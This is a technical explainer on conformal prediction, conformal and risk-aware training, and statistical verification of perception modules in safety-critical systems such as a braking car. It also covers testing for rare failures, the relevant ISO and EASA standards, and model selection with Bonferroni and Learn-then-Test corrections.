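A controller can allow for a module's errors if it has an estimate of how large they might be, but the module's own estimate can be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects this estimate by comparing the module's outputs with ground truth on held-out examples. It turns each output into a set of possible values, such as a range of distances, that contains the true value at a chosen rate. Engineers can also train the module so that these sets lead to good decisions.

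### From past errors to a set of possible values

The most common version is split conformal prediction. For the braking car, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labeled approaches that the module has not trained on. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each approach a score that is higher when the module's output is worse. Here the score is the size of the error, |ŝ − s|.
3. Choose an error rate α. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
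4. For a new image, output every distance whose score would be at most q, which is the range from ŝ − q to ŝ + q.

With 99 scores and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. If the new approach does not differ systematically from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the range contains the true distance. For the original module, with no bias and a 2 m spread, q would be about 3.3 m.

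Coverage is the rate at which the sets contain the truth. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that coverage is at least 1 − α however poor the module is and whatever distribution its errors follow, provided the data are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Independent samples from the same mix of situations meet this condition, but a closed loop can break it because the module's errors affect its later inputs.

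The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 scores, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. Low error rates also need more data, because the threshold is finite only if the target error rate α is at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. An error rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 examples.

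### Equal coverage, different decisions

Suppose the car now brakes when the shortest distance in the range falls to 40 m, its stopping distance. With a range of ŝ ± 3.3 m, it stops 3.3 m short of the obstacle on average. A worse module with a 4 m spread would need a range of ŝ ± 6.6 m for the same coverage, so the car would stop twice as far from it. In traffic, sets that are too large can cover the whole road ahead and leave the planner with no acceptable route.

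Coverage also doesn't determine how often the car crashes. All three ranges in the table use the module with the 2 m spread.

| Range of distances | Coverage | Width | Approaches that end in a crash | Average gap after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ŝ − 2.6 m upward, with no limit | 90% | Unlimited | 10% | 2.6 m |
| From ŝ − 3.3 m to ŝ + 3.3 m | 90% | 6.6 m | 5% | 3.3 m |
| From ŝ − 5.0 m to ŝ + 2.6 m | 90% | 7.6 m | 0.6% | 5.0 m |

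The car crashes only when the obstacle is closer than the near end of the range. If the obstacle is beyond the far end, the range is also wrong, but the car stops early instead of crashing. A developer who wanted the narrowest range would choose ŝ ± 3.3 m, although a range only 1 m wider cuts crashes by a factor of eight.

### Training for smaller sets

Ordinary training ignores the calibration that comes afterward. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) introduced conformal training, which simulates calibration throughout training. The method applies to classifiers, which give each possible label a probability. It splits every batch of training images in half and uses one half to calculate a probability threshold τ. For each image in the other half, it forms a set of the labels with a probability of at least τ, then adjusts the network to make these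 sets smaller.

Adjusting the network requires gradients, but a label is either in a set or not. Stutz and colleagues therefore gave each label a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

membership = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − τ)/T)),

where p is the label's probability and T controls how gradual the change is. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with τ = 0.10 and T = 0.05. Their memberships are about 1.00, 0.73 and 0.27, so the set has a size of 2.0. The loss penalizes any size above one.

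They also replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation, so that gradients flow through τ. If the network shrinks the sets by giving true labels low probabilities, τ falls and the sets grow again. The network therefore has to separate true labels from false ones.

The experiments used standard image datasets and prediction sets with 99% coverage. The table shows the average number of labels in a set. Bellotti's fixed-threshold method trains for small sets without simulating calibration. The last column shows results with an added loss term that rewards including the true label in the set.

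| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed threshold | Conformal training | Conformal training with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.78 | 10.44 |

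The improvement is large for clothing and small elsewhere. Without the added term, conformal training made no difference for letters and slightly enlarged the sets on CIFAR-100. Changing the score can matter more than changing the training. With another common score, conformal training cut the average set on CIFAR-100 from 16.62 labels to 12.73, but the ordinary network in the table already had smaller sets than that.

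The method can also control which mistakes the sets contain. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues penalized sets that included "cat" when the image showed something else. The share of non-cat images whose sets included "cat" fell from 37% to 26%, while the average set grew only from 2.84 to 2.92 labels. A developer could use the same penalty to keep a car from braking for traffic cones that it might mistake for pedestrians, provided that the sets for real pedestrians still include "pedestrian".

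Conformal training on MNIST failed with batches of 100, probably because 50 calibration images are too few for 99% coverage. The rule for k would give 51, but there are only 50 scores. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) later proved that estimating the threshold from batches of size s causes a learning error that shrinks no faster than 1/s. Conformal training can also reduce ordinary accuracy, by 2% to 6% when Stutz and colleagues trained networks from scratch.

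### Training on the cost of the decision

The braking example shows why a smaller set is not always a better one. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, trained on the cost of the resulting decision instead. Their controller receives a set Ω(x) of possible outcomes and chooses the decision with the best worst case:

z*(x) = the z that minimizes [max f(y, z) over all y in Ω(x)],

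where f(y, z) is the cost of decision z if the outcome is y. The true outcome then determines the actual cost, f(y, z*(x)), which serves as the training loss. Its gradient passes back through the decision, the set and the calibration threshold to the network.

Yeh and colleagues could differentiate the threshold without a smooth approximation. The threshold is one of the scores in the batch, so its gradient is the gradient of that score. That gradient comes from a single example, which could make training noisy.

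One test involved a large battery used to trade electricity. A network forecasts prices for the next 24 hours, and the controller plans when to charge and discharge. The cost combines lost profit with penalties for fast charging and for straying far from half charge. The baseline networks were trained with ordinary losses and then given the same conformal calibration. Training on the decision's cost gave better results, with similar coverage, for every set shape and every error rate tested, from 1% to 20%. The best version improved the cost by up to 42% over the best box-shaped baseline and up to 209% over the best ellipse. Part of this gain comes from a more flexible set shape, which the network also learned.

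The effect of training is clearer in a simulated investment task, because the networks compared there use the same shape. The table gives average returns for sets with a target coverage of 99%. Actual coverage ranged from 98.4% to 99.3%.

| Shape of the set | Ordinary training | Training on the decision's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Ellipse | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Flexible convex shape | 0.95 | 1.45 |

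However, a stronger baseline, which trained a forecaster and then a separate model of its errors, reached 1.41 with a box. The best new method beat this baseline by only 0.07, and returns varied by more than that between runs.

It's not clear how well the approach would work for driving. It requires a cost function that is convex in the decision, so that a compromise between two decisions is never worse than both. Swerving left or right around an obstacle may be safe, but a compromise between the two would hit it. Deglurkar and colleagues also point out that work on optimal sets covers only controllers that plan for the worst case in a set, while real systems often use uncertainty in less formal ways.

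### Why the final calibration needs fresh data

After either kind of training, engineers discard the thresholds computed on the training batches and calibrate the module on examples that were not used in training. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new images, so the two sets of errors are not exchangeable.

Suppose the errors in the braking car's distance estimates have a spread of 0.5 m on the training images and 2 m on new ones. Calibrating on the training images would give a range of about ŝ ± 0.8 m. That range would contain 90% of the true distances in the training data but only 32% of those on the road, and the car would crash in about a third of approaches. Calibrating on new images would widen the range to ŝ ± 3.3 m, which would contain 90% of the true distances on the road.

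The same problem arises if engineers calibrate a module, dislike the result and use the calibration examples to improve it. They then need a fresh calibration set each time they retrain, and a low error rate can require thousands of labeled examples per set.

Fresh data must also resemble the conditions the system will operate in. When Yeh and colleagues calibrated the battery forecaster on earlier days and tested it on later ones, coverage fell below the target. The ellipses and flexible sets generally lost more coverage than the boxes, perhaps because they fitted the earlier prices too closely.

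### Coverage in each dangerous state

Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, average coverage is still 90%. If the small group consists of pedestrians in the dark, that average gives little assurance of safety.

The braking car has a milder version of this problem. Suppose 20% of approaches are in fog, and the module's spread is 1 m in clear weather and 3 m in fog. One could calibrate on all approaches together or use a separate threshold for each kind of weather.

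| Calibration | Range in clear weather | Range in fog | Coverage in clear weather | Coverage in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches together | ŝ ± 2.4 m | ŝ ± 2.4 m | 98% | 57% |
| Separate thresholds | ŝ ± 1.6 m | ŝ ± 4.9 m | 90% | 90% |

With a single threshold, the car crashes in about 21% of foggy approaches. Separate thresholds for fog and clear weather cut this to 5%, but raise the clear-weather rate from about 1% to 5%. The overall crash rate is 5% either way. Engineers who want fewer crashes in both conditions have to choose a lower error rate or improve the module.

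Separate thresholds work only if the car can tell that it is in fog. Class-conditional calibration avoids this requirement by grouping the calibration examples by their true label and computing a threshold for each label. To decide whether "pedestrian" belongs in the set, the program uses the threshold computed from the pedestrian examples. The sets then contain "pedestrian" for at least 90% of pedestrians, however rare they are. Engineers can also choose a lower error rate for pedestrians than for traffic cones.

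Engineers could extend the idea to states. For the taxiing aircraft, they could calculate one threshold from images taken near the runway's edge and another from images taken near its center. A position near the edge would stay in the set if the module's error would be within the edge threshold if the aircraft were there. Like a perception contract, this limits the module's output for each true state, but the limit holds only at a chosen rate.

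Each group needs its own calibration data. If 20 of the 99 calibration approaches are in fog, the standard deviation of coverage in fog is about 6 percentage points, twice that for the whole set. The standard deviation is larger still for smaller groups. Coverage within each group is also still an average. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee coverage for every input without further assumptions.

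### Controlling a chosen loss instead of coverage

Even with perfect coverage, meaning the range always contains the true distance, the car would crash if it needed 60 m to stop on a wet road and had less. Coverage limits the failure rate only if the controller chooses an action that is safe for every state in the set, and such an action may not exist. Even then, the limit applies to each decision, not to a whole trip.

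Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace coverage with a loss that the engineers choose. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, such as the braking margin, and let L_i(λ) be the loss in calibration case i. If no loss can exceed B, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in a new case is then at most α. The extra B is the worst possible loss, which is assumed for the unseen case. If the loss is 1 when the set does not contain the true value and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

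For the braking car, the loss could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With 99 simulated approaches and a limit of 5%, engineers would choose the smallest margin that allows at most four crashes, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. Because the simulations include the wet roads and the controller, the limit applies to crashes themselves.

The proof requires that more caution never increases the loss in any individual case. Braking earlier violates this condition if it causes a rear-end collision, which was NHTSA's concern about the Zoox vehicles that braked too hard. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the engineers choose.

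One proposed remedy counts a case as a failure at a given margin if it fails at any larger margin. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. If 10% of simulated approaches end in a rear collision at the largest margin, those approaches count as failures at every margin, so no setting can meet a 5% limit.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with averaging the losses before making the adjustment. Averaging first is less pessimistic, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the expected loss can exceed α when engineers choose from a finite list of settings, though it describes the bound as relatively coarse.

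### Training the module for risk control

Risk control can meet its limit by making a system so cautious that it is nearly useless. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes risk control in training. Half of each batch determines the setting λ that keeps the chosen loss within its limit, and the network learns to improve performance on the other half at that setting.

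They tested the method on a network that marks polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images of the colon. The loss to control was the share of polyp pixels the network misses. The table shows the share of healthy pixels it wrongly marks as polyp. Every network went through risk control on fresh data after training.

| Limit on missed polyp pixels | Original network | Extra ordinary training | Conformal risk training |
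|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 81% | 47% |
| 5% | 52% | 58% | 39% |
| 10% | 26% | 29% | 15% |

All the networks missed close to the permitted share of polyp pixels. More training on the standard loss helped little or not at all, so the gains came from changing the objective. Standard accuracy measures would not have shown these gains, because the network trained for the 1% limit had a standard loss about four times as high as the original network's. That network still marked almost half of the healthy pixels, so a strict limit is hard to meet even with a module trained for it.

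Yeh and colleagues also extended the method to CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. They tested this on the battery, where λ scales the planned charging and discharging between zero and the full plan. Conformal risk training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over applying the same risk control to the original forecaster. Training on the decision's cost and adding risk control only afterward brought no improvement. The forecasts from the network trained with risk control let the controller use more of the battery's capacity within the same limit on financial losses.

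The guarantee depends on knowing the worst possible loss. For the battery, Yeh and colleagues set this bound at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it. A larger loss could still occur, and CVaR is most useful when such losses matter. For a car, engineers can assign every crash a loss of 1. This gives the loss a known maximum but treats a scratched bumper and a fatal collision as equally bad. If they assign a fatal collision a loss of 1,000 instead, they need almost 100,000 calibration cases to keep the term B/(n + 1) alone from pushing the average loss above 0.01, even if none of those cases ends in a collision.

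## What must be demonstrated when ground truth is unavailable at runtime?

Calibration, retraining and risk control all use ground truth, which the system no longer has once it is on the road. Suppose the braking car's module must never overestimate an obstacle's distance by more than 5 m, and it reports an obstacle at 50 m. The module has met the requirement if the obstacle is really at 48 m, but violated it if the obstacle is at 43 m. The car receives the same number in both cases, and it can't tell them apart without the true distance, which is what the module is there to estimate.

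A perception contract bounds the module's output for each true state, so engineers can use it to verify a system offline but not to monitor it in operation, as Miao, Darir and Mitra point out in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). (Their own method works backward from an output to the states that could have produced it.)

A second sensor catches only some errors. If the camera module reports 50 m and a radar reports 44 m, at least one is wrong. If both report 50 m, they may be right, or both may have missed the obstacle and measured the distance to a sign behind it.

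The ground truth for a forecast becomes available later. If a forecaster predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, the car can compare the prediction with the pedestrian's actual position once those three seconds have passed. At 20 m/s, the car has traveled 60 m by then, so the comparison comes too late to inform the action that relied on the forecast. Developers can still store the scene and use it the next time they retrain the forecaster.

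Even this ground truth is imperfect, because the car gets the pedestrian's later position from its own perception module, which may be wrong. The recording also shows only what happened after the action the car took. If the car slows down for a pedestrian who then crosses, nobody knows whether she would have crossed in front of a faster car.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

A demonstration before deployment has to support the claims that the module meets its requirement and that meeting the requirement makes the system safe. For a perception contract, these claims are called conformance and correctness, respectively.

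Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, make a related distinction between faults and failures. A fault occurs when the perception module violates its specification, and a failure occurs when the whole system acts unsafely. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure | fault) P(fault) + P(failure | no fault) P(no fault).

Evidence for the first claim bounds P(fault), and evidence for the second bounds P(failure | no fault). Rueß and Burton simplify the calculation by assuming that only a perception fault can cause a failure, which makes P(failure | no fault) zero. Under this assumption, if the module has a fault in 1% of approaches and 5% of those end in a crash, the crash rate is 0.05%. But the assumption is the second claim, so engineers can't rely on it without evidence.

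An experiment by Miao and colleagues suggests what can happen when only the second claim holds. They simulated a car that follows another car and stays in its lane, using two neural networks to estimate its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane. The original system violated its safety specification in 45 scenarios, and a correction based on perception contracts prevented the violation in 33 of them. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the networks' outputs did not fully conform to what the method had learned from data, in which case a safety argument that assumes conformance does not cover them.

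A module can also pass its test when the requirement is wrong. The requirement b + 3.09σ < 5 m is sufficient only if the car can stop within 40 m. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m. The unbiased module with a 1.5 m spread still meets the requirement, but the car brakes about 45 m from the obstacle and crashes in almost every approach. Testing the module on more labeled images would not reveal the problem, because the module's errors have not changed.

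Conversely, a bad module can pass a test of the whole system. Suppose engineers test the car at 15 m/s, when it needs only 22.5 m to stop. A module with a 5 m spread passes easily, since only an error of more than 22.5 m would cause a crash. At 20 m/s, the same module causes a crash in 16% of approaches.

Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the controller brakes at an estimated 42 m instead of 45 m, but the module underestimates distances by 3 m. The car then brakes at a true distance of 45 m on average, with a 2 m spread, and crashes in 0.6% of approaches, the same rate as the original car. If retraining later removes the module's bias, the crash rate rises to 16%. Testing each claim separately would have revealed both mistakes.

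Separate evidence also makes updates easier. Rueß and Burton note that a specification for the perception module lets developers work on the module largely independently of the controller. If they later replace the controller, their tests of the module remain valid as long as the new controller tolerates every output the old one did.

### Where ground truth comes from before deployment

To test the first claim, engineers need a reference to compare with the module's output. They usually call this reference ground truth, but it has errors of its own.

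Simulators give the exact position of every object as a reference, but their images may be unrealistic. If the simulated rain lacks the reflections and smeared lights of real rain, the test is too easy.

**Instrumented vehicles and test ranges** provide real images. Engineers can put precise satellite receivers on both the car and the obstacle and, in good conditions, measure their positions to within a few centimeters. Mismatched clocks can cause larger position errors. If the camera's clock and the receiver's clock differ by 0.05 seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 m between the image and the measurement. A test range also contains only the situations engineers thought to set up, often with dummies instead of pedestrians.

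**Human labels** cover ordinary traffic, where other road users carry no receivers. Labelers draw boxes around objects in camera images or laser scans. A distant car may reflect only a few laser points, so labelers must partly guess where its far side is. They can also overlook dark or partly hidden objects, which are often the ones the module misses too.

Offline labeling uses later frames of a recording to improve the labels for earlier ones. If a cyclist disappears behind a van and reappears, a program can fill in the missing part of the path, but the program has to assume how the cyclist moved. Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 m/s, is hidden for three seconds, and stands still for the middle second. Labels that assume a constant speed between the two sightings would be wrong by up to 1.7 m. A cyclist who is never visible in the recording gets no label.

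Testing a forecaster requires many recordings, because each recording shows only one of the possible futures. If a forecaster gives a pedestrian a 70% chance of crossing and she waits, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Engineers have to collect many scenes where the forecast was 70% and check that pedestrians crossed in about 70% of them.

The effect of label errors depends on whether the module makes the same errors. Suppose the module's errors have a spread of 1.5 m and the label errors are independent of them, with a spread of 1 m. The measured spread is √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 m, so b + 3.09σ appears to be 5.6 m and an acceptable module fails.

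Errors that the module shares with the labeling program are more dangerous. Suppose the module's true spread is 2 m, and the labeling program uses the same camera and misjudges some vehicles in the same way. If the shared part of the error has a spread of 1.3 m, that part cancels out in the comparison and the measured spread is only 1.5 m. The module appears to score 4.6 m and passes, although its true score is 6.2 m.

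Label errors also make rare misses hard to count. If the module misses one obstacle in 1,000 and one label in 100 is wrong, a test with 10,000 obstacles contains about 10 real misses and 100 labeling mistakes. People can check every case where the module and the label disagree. This removes most of the errors wrongly attributed to the module, but it can't find an obstacle that both missed. To find those, engineers need a different kind of sensor or a test range with known obstacles.

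### How closely simulated results match real ones

Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results for three of their robot policies. They used two types of task, picking an object out of clutter and opening a cabinet drawer, each in a familiar setting and an altered one. They ran each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and setting 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot arm, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of results.

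| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed without a safety violation | 0.88 |
| Safety violation | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the policies correctly by safe success in all four pairs of task and setting. It also reproduced some of the failures seen in the laboratory, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening the drawer. But the simulator gave almost no indication of how often violations would happen.

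The last correlation is uncertain because, with only 12 combinations, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Each rate is also a rough estimate, since it comes from 30 runs. If a policy violates the specification 20% of the time, the standard error is 7 percentage points. An operator judged the real runs by eye, a program judged the simulated ones, and the scenes matched only approximately, so these differences may account for some of the disagreement.

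The figures come from policies that control a whole robot, but they show that a simulator can rank systems well and still predict their violation rates poorly. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the simulated and real rates are equal. If a simulator always gave half the real failure rate, the correlation would be 1, but a system that failed 0.2% of the time in reality could pass a 0.1% limit in simulation.

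For rare failures, checking a simulated rate directly would take thousands of real runs, which simulation was meant to avoid. Comparing the module's errors on real images and on simulated images of the same scenes requires less real data. About 200 independent pairs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of each set of errors with a standard error of 5%. If the standard deviation is 1.5 m in simulation and 1.9 m in reality, an unbiased module passes in simulation but fails on real images. However, 200 pairs provide little information about errors that occur once in 1,000 images.

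### How many tests are enough?

A statistical test of safety needs a limit on the failure rate, a clear definition of the operating conditions, and independent test runs sampled from those conditions. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers choose n so that this probability is at most δ, the risk they accept of passing a system that fails at rate p:

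n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

After 2,995 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001 per run. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts 30 seconds, that is 25,000 hours of driving, or nearly three years without a break. To support the limit typical for catastrophic failures in aviation, one in a billion hours, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure.

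When some runs fail, engineers can use an exact binomial bound. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value p for which

P(at most k failures in n runs) = δ.

The table shows how many runs are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. The last column gives the chance that a system passes if its true failure rate is 0.0005, half the limit.

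| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects the better system almost four times out of five. A developer who expects an occasional failure may be better off planning a longer test.

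Engineers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, but if they see one failure, they extend the test to 4,740 runs and pass the system if no second failure occurs. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise this figure.

The usual approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, can be badly wrong when failures are few. In the earlier example with two failures in 100 trials, the module met its requirement only if the true rate was at most 4.4%. The approximation gives an upper bound of 4.3%, so the module would pass, but the exact bound is 6.2%, so it should not pass. With no failures, the approximation gives a bound of zero after any number of runs.

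Counting camera frames can easily overstate the number of independent tests. Suppose a test contains 100 approaches with 30 frames each. If an error usually lasts for a whole approach, the 3,000 frames amount to only about 100 independent tests. With no failures, they support a failure rate below 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would support. The runs must also have played no part in choosing the module, because a module chosen for its score on a test set tends to look better there than it is.

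Testing the two claims separately can take more runs than testing the whole system. To support a total failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence, engineers could show two things with 97.5% confidence each:

- The module violates its requirement in fewer than 0.05% of runs.
- The system fails in fewer than 0.05% of the runs in which the module meets its requirement.

Each of the two tests takes 7,376 runs without a violation or failure, so the total is about 14,750. But if engineers can prove that meeting the requirement makes the system safe, only the module needs a statistical test, and 2,995 runs are enough. These runs can be labeled recordings of approaches, which are much cheaper than crash tests.

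### Testing for rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, then correcting for the difference in frequency. If situation x has probability p(x) in operation and q(x) in the test, a failure in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. For example, if fog makes up 1% of driving and 50% of the test, each failure in fog counts as 0.02 failures.

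The car whose module places obstacles 3 m too close crashes in about 0.003% of approaches. Ordinary simulation would need about 3.2 million runs to estimate this rate with a 10% standard error. Engineers could instead draw errors from a Gaussian distribution centered on 5 m, the error at which crashes begin. Half the runs would then end in a crash, and about 450 runs would give the same precision.

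However, the correction is only as accurate as p(x). The calculation above assumes Gaussian errors. If the module also failed to detect one obstacle in 10,000, the true crash rate would be 0.013%, but importance sampling would still give 0.003% with apparently high precision.

The method can also neglect situations that engineers consider safe. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving and clear weather 99%, and a test of 500 runs in each produces 10 failures in fog and none in clear weather. Each fog failure has a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.02%. But 500 successful runs show only that the failure rate in clear weather is below 0.6%, so the overall rate could be much higher than the estimate. To limit this problem, engineers can draw part of the test from ordinary operating conditions. If they draw 10% of the runs this way, no single failure counts as more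 than ten.

Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely ways for the system to fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise and pedestrian movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. This can uncover a problem in far fewer runs than random testing.

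Adaptive stress testing doesn't measure the failure rate. The most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to failure might have a probability of one in a billion, but if a million others about as likely also lead to failure, the total is about one in 1,000. A search that finds no failures usually gives no explicit level of confidence, as Rueß and Burton note. Both importance sampling and adaptive stress testing also need a realistic simulator and realistic probabilities for the disturbances.

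In ordinary software, engineers can also measure how much of the code their tests have run, but the equivalent measures for neural networks work poorly. According to Rueß and Burton, a single test case can satisfy the simplest one, neuron coverage, while a stricter criterion from aviation software can require a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Tests can instead cover combinations of conditions, such as rain, darkness and glare. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen scenes can include every combination of any two conditions. However, some failures need more than two. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode involving a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A test that covers every pair could easily miss such a combination.

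### What standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two main documents on this problem for road vehicles. One, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), deals with hazards that can arise even when no part has broken. It covers systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless cars.

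ISO 21448 addresses risk from performance insufficiencies, such as a module that misjudges distances in fog, and from insufficiencies of specification, such as a requirement that omits wet roads. These two sources of risk correspond roughly to the two claims. The standard provides a framework for arguing that neither source creates an unreasonable risk, and guidance on design, verification and validation. It also has chapters on evaluating the remaining risk, recommending a system for release, and dealing with problems that appear in operation.

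ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to vehicle systems that use AI and focuses mainly on machine learning. It describes properties that developers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim". A draft from August 2024 includes sections on choosing metrics and thresholds, deriving safety requirements, and managing data. ISO has listed ISO 21448 as "to be revised" since October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026, but their 2022 and 2024 editions remain the published versions.

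The stated scope of each document calls for an argument but sets no universal failure rate or number of test runs. Developers often present this argument as a safety case, which links each claim about the system to evidence. For the braking car, one branch would contain the proof or simulations behind the requirement, and another would contain the module's test results. Rueß and Burton recommend searching systematically for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. In this case, the labels might share the module's errors. They also warn that methods for combining all the evidence into a single confidence score can give implausible results.

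The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules on machine learning. It published Issue 2 of its guidance in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on June 3, 2026. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and EASA opened it for ten weeks of consultation. Separate specifications proposed in November 2025 respond to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

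In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a system performs its function safely and reliably within declared operating conditions. It suggests that authorities ask how developers selected and labeled their data, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases, and how the results connect to the whole system's safety assessment. EASA also wants to know how operators will detect declining performance after deployment, which is difficult without ground truth.

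The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how heavily the system relies on AI. EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that organizations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified. On that principle, a program that automatically labels test images would probably need qualification unless people or other sensors checked its labels.

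## How should one model be selected from several?

By the final tests, engineers usually have several versions of a module to choose from. They may have trained a network from several random starting points, or be comparing a single network with an ensemble. A detector also needs a threshold, the confidence above which it reports an object, and each threshold gives a different detector. If the module outputs its uncertainty, engineers also have to decide which uncertainty measure to pair with which planner.

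The model with the best results may be the safest, or it may have been lucky. The more models engineers test, the more likely it is that luck explains the best score.

### How luck adds up

Suppose the safety specification requires that fewer than 1% of runs fail. A model with a true failure rate of 1% doesn't meet it, but has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). If engineers test 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one completes all 300 of its runs without a failure is about 63%. They would then deploy that model because of its test record, even though it violates the specification.

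The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 models then has an allowance of 0.25%, so it needs 597 failure-free runs instead of 299. The chance that at least one unsafe model passes can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 5%. This holds even if the models tend to fail in the same situations, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

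Adding candidates lengthens the test only slowly. With 200 candidates, each model needs 826 failure-free runs, and with 2,000 it needs 1,055. The correction also makes it harder for a good model to pass. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, but only a 55% chance of completing 597.

If the test compares outputs with ground truth, all the candidates can use the same labeled recordings. In a closed-loop test, each candidate needs its own runs, so 20 candidates need almost 12,000 runs in total.

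*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much accuracy a model appears to gain when its hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't determine, are chosen on the test data. The method chooses them once on the test data and once on separate validation data, then takes the difference between the two models' accuracy on the test data.

### Learn then Test

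Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this correction into a general method:

1. List the candidates and choose the highest acceptable failure rate α and the error allowance δ.
2. Test each candidate and calculate its p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if its true failure rate were α.
3. With N candidates, approve those whose p-value is at most δ/N.
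4. Choose any approved candidate.

The table shows p-values for a limit of 1%. With an allowance of 5%, a single candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.05, while each of 20 candidates needs a p-value of at most 0.0025.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | p-value | Passes as the only candidate | Passes as one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0027 | Yes | No |
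| 4 | 0.029 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.066 | No | No |

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the approved candidates meet the limit, so engineers can pick the fastest or most accurate one, even if they use the same test data to compare them.

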